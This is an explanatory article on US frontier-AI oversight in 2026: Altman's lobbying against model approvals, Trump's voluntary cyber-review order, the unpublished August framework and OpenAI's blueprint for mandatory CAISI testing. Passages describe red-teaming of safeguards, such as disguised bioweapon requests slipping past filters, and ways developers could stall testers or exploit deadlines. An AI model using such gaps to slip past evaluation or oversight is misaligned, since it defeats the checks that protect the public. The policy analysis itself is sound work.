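# Sam Altman's June 2026 appeal to Congress: fund AI testing, do not require model approvals

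## What Altman asked Congress for in June 2026

On Wednesday, June 3, 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, went to Washington with two requests about government oversight of advanced AI. He wanted lawmakers to reject any rule requiring developers to get government approval before releasing a new model, and to give the Commerce Department more money and more scientists to test such models. The day before, President Donald Trump had signed an executive order inviting developers to let the government examine some models before release. OpenAI also published a nine-page policy paper that Wednesday, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), subtitled "A blueprint for a federal framework" and dated June 2. The paper goes further than Altman's two requests.

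### Testing, mandatory testing and approval

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of tasks, such as writing software, answering questions about chemistry and drafting a contract. These abilities emerge from training on very large amounts of data rather than being programmed one by one, so a developer finds out what a new model can do, and what harm it could help someone do, largely by testing it.

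Pre-release evaluation is an organised way of doing this before the public gets access. Testers measure dangerous abilities. They may give the model software with a security flaw to see whether it finds the flaw and writes a working attack. They also test the safeguards, for instance by asking for help with a biological weapon in many disguised forms and counting how often the model complies. The testers then produce a set of findings and, usually, advice on what to fix.

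Within the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does much of this work. CAISI is a small body in the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It tests models under voluntary agreements with their developers and concentrates on cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons. NIST's website now lists it as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after Trump ordered agencies in September 2026 to replace "AI" with "SI" or "superintelligence" (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*).

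Testing does not by itself determine whether a model is released. Suppose testers find that a new model can break into a company's network without human help. Under a voluntary scheme, they know this only because the developer chose to give them access, and the developer may still release the model. CAISI has worked on those terms, and according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, nobody in the federal government or at the AI companies has a legal duty to act on its results. Mandatory testing requires the developer to submit the model, but the developer still decides whether to release it. Under pre-release approval, also called licensing or preclearance, the developer cannot release the model until the government approves it.

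If a review runs late, an approval rule keeps the model off the market until the review is finished. Whether a testing requirement does the same depends on how Congress writes it. If the law forbids release until testing is complete and sets no time limit, an overworked agency can hold a model back for months without formally refusing it, and mandatory testing becomes harder to distinguish from approval.

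### Why approval was a live idea

Two months earlier, few people in Washington were discussing an approval rule, and the Trump administration had favoured a hands-off policy on AI. In April, Anthropic, the rival company that makes the Claude models, disclosed that its new Mythos model was unusually good at finding security holes in computer systems. MeriTalk's *White House weighs safety reviews for frontier AI models* reports that Anthropic gave the model only to a select group of technology companies because it could find such holes and potentially exploit them. Semafor's *Sam Altman goes to the Hill as OpenAI preps policy framework* says the news "sent shockwaves" through the industry and Capitol Hill.

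The government first responded with more testing. On May 5 the Commerce Department announced agreements under which CAISI would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, and a spokesperson said that the existing arrangements with OpenAI and Anthropic continued in updated form, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). A day later Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, went further. He said the White House was studying an order under which models that might create vulnerabilities would be released to the public only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The comparison describes an approval rule rather than just a testing requirement, because a drug maker may not sell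 a new medicine until the Food and Drug Administration approves it.

The idea quickly lost support inside the administration. By May 8 the draft order did not require approval, according to unnamed people cited in Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026). David Sacks, a venture capitalist who had advised Trump on AI, still told a senior White House official that he worried voluntary reviews might one day become mandatory, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump abandons FDA for AI proposal*. Trump signed the order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2. It provides for a voluntary review of models with advanced cyber abilities and states that its review section authorises no mandatory licensing or preclearance.

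When Altman arrived, the White House had already disowned, at least on paper, the approval requirement he came to argue against, in a clause of an executive order. But the order does not bind Congress, and this Congress or a later one could still write the requirement into law. Reuters mentioned "proposals" for approval without naming a bill or a sponsor. Altman was heading off an idea that a senior official had put forward four weeks earlier.

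### The visit, and who vouches for what

The source for both requests is a statement that OpenAI issued on June 3, the day of the meetings, cited in the Reuters report *OpenAI's Altman to urge US lawmakers not to require AI model approvals* (Rozen, 2026). According to the report, Altman would oppose proposals to require approval of AI models and ask Congress for more money for AI testing at the Commerce Department. OpenAI wanted the department to expand its existing programme and add scientists with expertise in fields including cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. Neither the statement, as Reuters reported it, nor the blueprint gives a dollar figure for the request.

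The Next Web's *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* gave the same account but credited it to "people familiar with his message". It lists the same three kinds of scientist as Reuters, so it adds little independent support. Both stories describe what Altman planned to say, and neither quotes him. Semafor and the Associated Press (AP) quoted him on several subjects that week, but their accounts of the visit include no quote from him opposing an approval rule. There is good evidence that he took this message to Congress, since his company announced it, but it is much less clear how hard he pressed it or how lawmakers responded.

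The meetings themselves are better documented. UPI's *OpenAI CEO Altman to meet with politicians, officials in D.C* (2026) reported beforehand that an OpenAI representative had confirmed Altman would see White House officials, that representatives of House Speaker Mike Johnson and House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries had confirmed their meetings to CNBC, and that Senator Bernie Sanders had told CNN that Altman had asked to see him. Bloomberg also reported the planned White House, Johnson and Sanders meetings, in a story that Claims Journal reprinted as *OpenAI CEO to Share Oversight Ideas in Wake of Trump AI Order* (2026). Afterwards, Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Altman had met Johnson, Sanders, Senate Minority Leader Chuck Schumer and House Democrats working on AI, and Semafor reporters spoke to him on his way into Jeffries's office. The administration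 officials he saw included Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief science and technology adviser, according to the AP. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, was also due to see him, but Semafor did not say whether she did.

Johnson told CNBC that he had a "very good, productive meeting" about what a "light touch" framework should look like, The Next Web reported. His words are consistent with Altman's position but do not commit him to it, because a light touch could mean voluntary testing, mandatory testing without a veto, or very little of either. The same day, Johnson said that House Republicans would release a national AI framework on Thursday, June 4, according to Bloomberg Law's *Johnson Expects National AI Framework to Be Released Thursday* (2026).

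The conversation with Sanders was mainly about money. Sanders, an independent from Vermont, had just proposed that a public wealth fund take a 50% stake in the large AI companies. The two men met for nearly an hour in the senator's office, Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported for the AP in *Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman's private one-hour meeting*. Citing people with knowledge of the conversation, they wrote that Altman also favoured public equity in AI companies but could not support 50%. Altman called the meeting "great" and added that the two men "obviously don't agree on everything". Sanders's spokesperson, Jeremy Slevin, said that Altman had committed to none of the senator's main points, which included opposition to the AI industry's growing election spending.

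OpenAI's official policy agenda also included sharing the proceeds of AI. Issued on June 3, it listed public wealth funds, portable benefits, tax changes and a stronger safety net, along with positions on child safety, deepfakes and data center electricity use (OpenAI, 2026).

### Two companies preparing to sell shares

That week, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to list on the stock market. Anthropic filed confidentially for an initial public offering (IPO) on Monday, June 1, after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. A confidential filing lets a company show its draft papers to the securities regulator before investors see them. OpenAI was preparing to do the same. Bloomberg expected its offering later in the year, and it could have valued the company at nearly $1 trillion. *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI?* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI had filed by June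 9. Later that month, Semafor's *White House limits OpenAI model release* cited a *New York Times* report that OpenAI was considering delaying the listing.

Rozen wrote in the Reuters report that federal requirements could hurt the industry's profits if they slowed the rollout of new models or made companies change how their products perform to meet security concerns. This was the news agency's own analysis, but some rewrites of the story blurred that. Devdiscourse's *Sam Altman Resists AI Approval Policies* (2026) presented the effect on OpenAI's profits as one of the concerns Altman would raise in Washington. Nothing in the Reuters text supports that, and it would have been an odd argument to make to politicians who were hearing from voters angry about AI.

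The analysis is sound but incomplete. A company about to ask investors for money has a clear reason to dislike a rule that lets an official postpone its next product indefinitely. That is a reason to read OpenAI's case carefully, though it does not show the case to be wrong. The same interest helps explain which kinds of oversight OpenAI could accept. A developer can plan for a test that takes some weeks and ends on a fixed date, but it can't easily tell investors in a prospectus how long an open-ended approval process will take.

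### The part the headlines missed

Most readers of the coverage would have concluded that OpenAI wanted testing to stay voluntary. The Next Web described the visit as in effect an argument for keeping Trump's review voluntary. Altman had given some grounds for that impression by writing on X on June 2 that the new order "gets the balance right". UPI also cited a report in The Hill that OpenAI was among the companies that had worked on the order with White House officials.

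The blueprint contradicts that reading, because in it OpenAI proposes that Congress require CAISI testing of the most capable frontier models before release. CAISI would examine a model's abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but its role would be "not to approve or block deployments". The developer would publish the findings, state how it had responded, and decide whether to release the model. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty.

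OpenAI was asking for voluntary review to become a legal duty, a change that the June order does not make and that Sacks had feared. Its executives presented this as a next step. Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, told reporters on June 3 that "we're going to need to even do more as we go forward". When Semafor asked Altman about the order and the blueprint's call for mandatory review, he said he believed policymakers could reconcile the two.

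The blueprint treats funding for testers as the first step toward required testing, while news reports present it as a substitute for regulation. Under the blueprint, Congress gives CAISI staff, computing power and legal standing, and the testing requirement begins only once the agency has "sufficient technical expertise and operational capacity". That capacity still matters after the law takes effect because of the time limit. *Democratic governance of frontier AI a markup*, an annotated reading of the blueprint by the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, points out that developers can release a model whenever CAISI runs late, so the requirement binds only as far as the agency can keep pace with new models. CAISI had a staff of roughly 30 and less than $15 million a year, according to a CNN report that the television station KEYT carried.

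## The voluntary review set up by Trump's June 2026 order

Trump created the voluntary government review in section 3 of Executive Order 14409, one day before Altman reached Washington. OpenAI wanted Congress to make the review compulsory. Most of the rest of the order concerns the government's own defences. Agencies must harden federal networks, hire more cybersecurity specialists and set up a Treasury-led clearinghouse where government and industry work together to find and patch software flaws. Section 3 gives officials a way to examine the AI models that could find such flaws first.

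### From a classified test to trusted partners

Trump gave the secretaries of the Treasury, War and Homeland Security 60 days, until August 1, to build the review. The War Department acts through the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks, and Homeland Security through the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian ones. The secretaries had to consult White House advisers and the Commerce Department, but the text the White House published does not mention CAISI, the Commerce body that OpenAI wanted in charge of testing instead of the NSA.

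The process starts with a classified set of tests, which the order calls a "benchmarking process", to measure a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies set a threshold on those tests, and a model that exceeds it becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director decides whether a particular model qualifies, after consulting CISA, the national cyber director and the president's science adviser. The definition considers only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that was poor at hacking but could guide someone through making a biological weapon. Developers cannot look up the threshold, although the agencies may share their assessments with them "as appropriate".

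From there, each step is optional for the developer. It can ask the government whether a model still under development is covered. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days, subject to protections for confidentiality, security and intellectual property. It can also work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" that will get the model early. The order does not define these partners, but it says their purpose is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. Another section names rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that should get better defensive tools. Early access is meant to give defenders time to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers can use the same model.

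In the order, the 30 days of government access come before the date the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners". Much of the press wrongly placed them before public release, including an NPR report that Michigan Public carried as *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) and the AP story in PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. Suppose a developer plans to give a model to a group of banks and utilities on September 1 and to everyone else on October 1. Under the order, the government can have the model from August 2, before any other outsider and 60 days before the public launch. On the press's reading, the government would get access on September 1 at the earliest, the same day as the banks and utilities.

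The order does not limit how long only trusted partners may have the model, or how long the NSA director may take to decide whether a model is covered. The 30-day period applies only to models already found to be covered. The order also does not specify what should happen if testers find something alarming. A developer could not go to court over a review that overran, because under its closing section the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

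Section 3 ends by stating that nothing in it "shall be construed to authorize" a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Agencies therefore cannot cite section 3 as authority to approve or refuse a release. But the order's closing section expressly preserves the powers agencies hold under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export control, to make Anthropic take two models offline.

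### How the order came about

Some officials had wanted a stricter scheme. The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* cites sources who said that members of the administration had considered an order requiring early government access to new models, and that some wanted to make review a condition of government contracts. Kevin Hassett went further on May 6, comparing model review to FDA drug approval. His comparison alarmed the industry enough that Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, posted reassurances on social media the next day, according to Raw Story's *Top White House official forced to clean up mess* (2026), which relays Politico's reporting.

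By then the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House office under Sean Cairncross, had been working with the companies for more than a week. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic gave feedback and indicated which wording they would not accept, an unnamed source told TechCentral.ie. The office's lawyers asked company representatives to sign non-disclosure agreements at the start of the meetings. The same source said the text never went through the usual review by other agencies.

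Trump was due to sign the draft order on Thursday, May 21, but called off the signing hours before the ceremony, according to the AP's *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI* (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026). Some executives were already flying to the ceremony. Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks had lobbied against the draft overnight, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Sacks told Trump that the companies were already cooperating, that a federal review could slow them down and give China an advantage, and that a voluntary scheme might later become compulsory. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated they favoured the voluntary review, according to Fortune's *Tech billionaires convince Trump to back off AI executive order* (2026).

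Trump said only that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Another explanation, which Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* attributes to Politico, is that the top chief executives could not attend and would have sent deputies. Days earlier, Steve Bannon, a longtime Trump ally, and more than 60 other conservative figures had urged the president to make testing mandatory.

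Some outlets reported that the May draft would make sharing models mandatory. *White House Executive Order Aims to Transform AI Model Releases* (Miller, 2026) said the White House planned to "mandate" that developers share models at least 90 days before public launch. The full draft, which Gizmodo printed, contradicts each part of that claim. Under its text, developers "would be able to" give access for up to 90 days before releasing a model to trusted partners. The draft also already contained the clause ruling out licensing. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), a close reading of the leaked draft by two legal scholars, also concluded that participation was voluntary and described the order as about as mild as a serious government response could be.

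Trump signed the order twelve days later. The only substantive change to the review section cut the period from 90 days to 30. Some companies had been pushing for a shorter period even before the cancelled ceremony, according to a CNN report relayed in Times of Oman's *White House to issue an executive order on govt review* (2026). One worry was product delays. Another, according to PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026), was that a long period might keep companies from sharing models with allied countries that do their own safety testing.

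NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026) reported that Sacks praised the signed order for expressly forbidding a new licensing regime. The draft he had helped to stop contained the same clause, word for word, so if he changed his mind because of the text, the signed order's shorter window must have been the reason.

The cut also reduces the number of models under review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, who pointed to a recent three-month period when companies released six models. At that pace, if every developer used the whole window, reviewers would have about six models at once with a 90-day window and about two with a 30-day window. But they would have a third of the time for each model, and testers may need weeks just to learn how to get the best performance out of an unfamiliar system.

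### The framework of August 2026

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework "was complete by the deadline" but did not describe its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The next day, officials went over it with company staff at the White House. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing people familiar with the discussions, that the administration did not intend to publish it. The June order requires secrecy only for the benchmarking process and neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework itself, so the administration chose to keep the whole document private.

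Accounts differ on how much the companies had seen by then. *Trump meets AI giants, Senate Dems decry 'unpredictable' governance* (Gioino, 2026) cites a Politico report that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had reviewed a draft and sent edits in late July. But Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* cites people familiar with the plans who said that these companies and Meta had not yet seen the details on the morning of the meeting. Both accounts can be true if the final version differed from the draft.

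The public knows the framework's contents only through people briefed at the meeting. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework defines a covered frontier model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and presents national security risks. It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The June order bases coverage only on cyber ability. Without the framework's text, outsiders cannot tell whether the new definition replaces the NSA's threshold or adds to it.

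The review covers only closed models, which stay on their developers' servers and which users reach through an app or a paid connection. The framework excludes open models, a large class of systems whose developers publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so that anyone can download and run them. It also expressly disclaims any restriction on open models after release. Testing before release matters more for open models, at least for those near the frontier, because a developer can withdraw a closed model or repair its safeguards after launch but cannot do so with copies of an open model already on other people's machines. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, points out that the exclusion also covers the models that worry Washington most, the open releases from the Chinese companies Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot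 AI. Even without the exclusion, a voluntary American scheme could hardly have compelled those companies to take part.

Under the framework, a developer hands over a model for up to 30 days. The model should be as close to launch-ready as possible, because officials told the companies they did not want early versions. It is kept in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several offices conduct the review, with no single agency in charge. Axios reported that "employees would be limited from accessing models" during the period. Nolan takes this to mean the developer's own staff. That would be a notable restriction, because companies often use new models internally for weeks before launch, and most oversight plans do not restrict that use.

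Because the review covers nearly finished models, testers see the system that customers will get, including its safeguards, and their findings apply directly to the product. But a developer that learns of a serious flaw a few weeks before launch has little time to retrain the model, and a company with a launch date and investors waiting will prefer a patch.

The meeting produced no official list of participants. The companies present agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan, and AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia as participants. The White House announced no agreements, according to Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026). OpenAI is the clearest case because it said publicly in the week of the order that it would comply, according to Dent's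 *OpenAI will let the US government review its AI models before release* (2026).

The government began reviewing new models before the framework existed, so the framework may have done little more than put existing practice in writing. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that officials worked closely with OpenAI before the July 9 release of GPT-5.6, and that Google said on July 21 that it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release.

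### The dispute over secrecy

Chris McGuire, a technology specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the decision not to publish "baffling" and wrote that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. People in the industry feared that companies outside the briefing would stay out because they could not judge terms they had not seen, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns* (2026). Smaller and open-source developers also worried that if customers came to treat a government review as a seal of approval, companies that could not get one might lose business to those that could.

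The choice of trusted partners raises a similar problem, because a bank with early access to a strong model can repair its systems weeks before a competitor without it. Axios reported that it was unclear who would qualify and whether any foreign government would. The European Union declined to comment, and Britain, whose AI Security Institute tests frontier models, did not respond.

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9 asking him to publish the framework. They ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute on the right. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) accepted that the government might withhold some parts for national security, but asked it to release the standards, structure and operating details. The letter also argued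 that Congress needed the document to write its own rules. This bears directly on Altman's appeal because, as of August, most lawmakers could not read the terms of the existing review.

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued earlier that month to enforce a freedom of information request for the framework and the legal authority behind it, according to Gold's *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (2026). Five Democratic senators had also asked the administration to explain, within 30 days, how it decides that a model is risky enough to restrict. They asked for an unclassified answer, with a classified annex if necessary, according to the questions excerpted in the Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). The framework was still not public on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains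 hidden* (2026).

On September 29, leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a separate voluntary accord with Trump. It calls for internal controls on frontier models, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord creates no legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Unlike the June order, which covers what companies show the government before release, the accord covers how they supervise themselves.

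The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 9, 2026) criticizes the basic design of the June review. It objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, so no outsider with the right expertise can catch a mistake. Its author, Mingyan Liu, proposes that federally funded research centres check the assessments, since they already hold security clearances and take no money from AI developers. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners. Neither the administration's August statements nor the reporting through early October gives the result of any review under the finished framework, so its effect on model safety is unknown.

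### Sanders, Thierer and the word "voluntary"

Critics attacked the order from opposite sides on the day Trump signed it. Senator Bernie Sanders said it was "voluntary and does almost nothing to protect Americans". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called it a win for the "military-industrial complex" and wrote of "the continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'". He expected officials to use such open-ended orders to gain influence over much more than model security, including content. After the August meeting he went further and called the framework a "de facto licensing regime".

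On the text alone, Sanders is close to right, because a developer can decline to take part, or take part and ignore the findings, without breaking any rule in the order. Frazier and Rozenshtein offer the best reply, though they wrote it in May about the unsigned draft. They argued that a modest process everyone understands would be better than none. Without an agreed process, they said, the government would still get access to new models, but through back channels and on terms that changed from case to case, and after a serious AI-enabled attack, a White House under pressure would improvise something worse. Their defence assumed stable rules, however, and keeping the framework private weakened it, because the public and companies that were not involved still could not see the rules.

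Thierer's charge is harder to settle from the text, because it concerns what happens when a company refuses. Sacks's answer, that the order forbids licensing, addresses only part of it. Officials do not need a licensing power if they can penalize refusal by other means. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, made this point in *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. She called the arrangement "soft compliance", in which a company has no real room to refuse once the White House sees a national security risk in its model.

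There is some evidence for her view. Hale (2026) reports in *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* that the White House publicly pressed Meta in June to submit its models, as OpenAI, Google and others were doing. Public pressure is much weaker than a licence requirement. The export-control directive to Anthropic and the government's request that OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners went much further, and both came within a month of the signing. Neither was based on section 3, so they do not prove that the review itself is compulsory, but a developer deciding in August whether to volunteer would have known about both.

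## OpenAI's plan for mandatory testing without a government veto

OpenAI's blueprint would legally require developers to submit their models to CAISI for testing, whereas the June order lets them refuse a review. Developers would still decide whether to release their models. OpenAI also recommends periodic outside assessments of how companies use AI internally and yearly audits of whether they follow their safety rules. It describes the testing plan in two paragraphs, calls its recommendations guiding principles, and omits most of the numbers, including the length of the evaluation deadline.

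### Building the agency first

Under the blueprint, Congress would first make CAISI permanent by law, fund it, and give it fast hiring powers like those used for CHIPS for America, the federal programme that subsidises computer chip factories. Experienced AI researchers could serve temporary terms in government. CAISI's director would report to the commerce secretary or another cabinet-level official. National security and scientific agencies would lend staff and share what they know about cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and CAISI would get access to classified computers for testing frontier models.

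OpenAI justifies this order by saying that a new institution is hard to build. It wants Congress to add duties gradually and to match each one with staff, money and legal authority. OpenAI sets no date for compulsory testing to start and does not say who would decide that the agency is ready. Congress could let the commerce secretary declare CAISI ready, or it could wait and pass a second law. If it waited, developers would not have to submit to testing until a later Congress acted, and a company that had turned against mandatory testing could argue each year that the agency needed more time.

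Fatima Faisal Khan, who wrote the Institute for Security and Technology's provision-by-provision analysis of the blueprint, expects the build-up to be less gradual than OpenAI suggests. CAISI would have to test models, write standards, certify outside assessors, coordinate with other agencies and foreign partners, and invent ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. All of this work would need the same few experts, and Khan warns that new agencies often underdeliver when they take on several unfamiliar tasks at once. OpenAI adds to the pressure by asking CAISI to treat self-improvement as an urgent priority.

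Many of those experts would come from the companies being tested, because hardly anyone else has experience building frontier models. Khan considers this revolving door nearly unavoidable. That makes rules to keep officials from judging a recent employer more important, but OpenAI proposes the hiring without proposing such rules.

### What CAISI would test, and who would act on the result

CAISI would assess a model's abilities, its safeguards, and the risk that remains when the two are combined in the finished product. A model that can write working attack code may pose little danger if the product reliably refuses such requests and the company watches for suspicious accounts. The same model would pose more risk with a weak filter.

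Suppose CAISI finds that disguising questions about dangerous viruses in a certain way gets them past a model's filter one time in twenty. It recommends a better filter and identity checks for some users. The developer may do both, improve only the filter, or release the model unchanged, provided it publishes the findings and its response.

Khan describes the result as "a well-funded government red team wired to a disclosure requirement". A red team is a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses. A developer that ignored the government team's advice would still face bad publicity when the findings came out, and legal liability if severe harm followed. Khan considers that workable for most of the framework, but not for the worst cases. If a model helped someone release a pathogen, a court could award damages only after the release.

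OpenAI's argument for the tests shows the same weakness. In July, Lehane (2026) wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that CAISI could shift safety work toward "preventing harm before it occurs" and make it depend less on accountability afterwards. Testing can do that when the developer accepts the advice, but otherwise the blueprint still relies on accountability after the harm has occurred.

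The plan relies heavily on publication, so it matters how much the public would see. A full account of how to get past a biology filter would help attackers, so some of it would have to stay secret. Companies would also write separate safety reports about their own models, and OpenAI would let them withhold material to protect security, trade secrets and proprietary information. Khan objects that those categories could cover almost anything and proposes that companies file the complete version confidentially with a regulator. CAISI would already have its own findings and could tell if a developer's summary left out the worst of them, but the blueprint gives the agency no express right to correct the summary in public.

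OpenAI also wants companies to remain free to show models to outside evaluators and independent researchers before or during the CAISI test. It argues that good evaluation needs many sources of expertise "rather than a single institutional gatekeeper". Testers miss things that other testers find, which is a good reason to have several of them but a weaker reason to deny all of them the power to stop a release. Khan accepts that keeping a lone government censor out of the process has real value in a free society, but considers the loss of the only hard stop a real harm to safety.

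### Small updates and large ones

Developers usually keep updating a model after release, based on how people use it. OpenAI calls this practice iterative deployment and wants the law to protect it. Testing every update would take up most of CAISI's time and make users wait for minor fixes, so the blueprint requires a new test only when a later version passes a threshold. Congress or CAISI would still have to define that threshold.

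That definition is hard to write because a system can change in important ways without a new model, as Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing*. A developer may alter how several copies of a model work together, make the model cheaper to run, or train it a little further. Outsiders often learn of such changes after the fact, and an assessment can become misleading within days or weeks. A threshold based only on the computing power used in training would miss many of these changes.

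If the law compared each version of a model with the one just before it, a developer could make ten modest improvements, none large enough to trigger a test, and end up with a much more capable model than the one CAISI examined. Comparing each version with the last one CAISI tested would prevent this.

### When CAISI runs out of time

If CAISI misses the evaluation deadline, the developer can release its model, whether the delay is due to bandwidth, hardware, staff or "other constraints". OpenAI does not say whether CAISI would then finish the test, or whether the developer would have to publish findings that arrived after the release.

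An example with invented numbers shows how the rule works. Four developers each submit a model on the same day. CAISI can test two models at a time, a test takes 45 days, and the evaluation deadline is 60 days. CAISI finishes testing the first two models on day 45 and starts on the other two, whose tests would run until day 90. On day 60 those tests are a third complete, and both developers may release their models.

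Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. In the invented example, 30 more days would move the deadline to day 90 and allow all four tests to finish, the last two on that day.

| Change to the example | Tests finished by the deadline |
|---|---|
| None | 2 of 4 |
| 15-day extension, to day 75 | 2 of 4 |
| 30-day extension, to day 90 | 4 of 4 |
| CAISI can test three models at a time | 3 of 4 |
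| CAISI cuts each test to 30 days | 4 of 4 |

A short extension would not help here, because no further test ends between day 60 and day 75. The outcome in the last row may be the most likely in practice. CAISI could shorten its tests without new money or a new law and avoid the embarrassment of missing a deadline. The public would see four completed evaluations and might not learn that each had received two-thirds of the planned time. OpenAI lists what a test should cover but sets no minimum depth.

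The 45 days are a long time by current standards. Brundage and colleagues found that outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, while certification in aviation and nuclear safety takes months. A statutory deadline of 60 days could give CAISI more time than most testers have now, if it could start testing the day a model arrived.

Whether it could start that day depends on how many models arrive and how close together. Running two 45-day tests at a time, CAISI could complete about 16 a year. At the pace Neil Chilson described, six releases in three months, a new model would arrive every 15 days, or about 24 a year. If CAISI finished every test it began, the first four models would get through on time and the fifth would be 15 days late. A 30-day extension would be enough for the fifth, but the ninth would miss even the longer deadline. Extensions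 would help the agency handle a temporary rush, but not a lasting shortage of testers.

Khan thinks the most serious flaw is that the rule "binds least when capacity is thinnest". CAISI may well be busiest when several companies are making rapid advances. Congress could also weaken the requirement without repealing it, by underfunding the agency. Khan proposes either keeping funding in line with the number of models or changing what happens when CAISI is late.

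OpenAI has a fair answer to part of this, since a deadline keeps a slow test from becoming a veto. An extension with a fixed end would keep most of that protection, because no developer in the example would wait more than 90 days. But it would also make being tested early more valuable. Developers whose models CAISI tests first could release on day 45, 15 days ahead of the others under OpenAI's rule and 45 days ahead with the extension. OpenAI proposes no rule for who goes first. If CAISI tested the most worrying models first, any that missed a full test would at least be the less dangerous ones.

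The blueprint also doesn't say when the countdown to the deadline starts or whether it can be paused. Brundage and colleagues list several ways developers delay testers, including limiting how many questions they can send a model per minute, updating the model partway through so that earlier results no longer count, and providing connections that fail after hours of testing. The phrase "other constraints" is loose enough to cover such delays, so a developer could benefit from its own poor service. Congress could prevent that by pausing the countdown until testers have working access.

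Elsewhere in the blueprint, OpenAI proposes that federal agencies refuse to use frontier systems that have not undergone "a recognized safety evaluation". A developer that released on day 60 with its test unfinished could therefore still lose government customers until CAISI finished the test, unless officials recognised some other evaluation. Khan regards purchasing rules as one of the more enforceable tools in the document, because the government already controls what it buys. But nobody has defined what counts as a recognised evaluation, and agencies might end up choosing from a short list of established companies.

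### Models that never leave the company

Testing before public release does not cover models that a company uses only internally. Developers use new systems internally first, including for research to build the next generation, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that companies could automate much of that research without outsiders noticing. The paper recommends standardised reports to governments and outside auditors.

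OpenAI proposes a similar system, which it calls independent technical assessments. CAISI would write the standards and certify qualified organisations. Developers above certain capability thresholds would have to let those organisations regularly examine their progress toward recursive self-improvement, powerful models used internally, security, internal monitoring and safeguards. Companies would give CAISI their own measurements of how much AI was speeding up their research, and the assessors would check these figures using CAISI's methods.

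The findings would go to CAISI, which would advise policymakers on whether further safeguards were needed. OpenAI does not ask for the findings to be published or say what should happen after an alarming result. By contrast, a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would require an assessor that found an imminent catastrophic risk to refer it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026).

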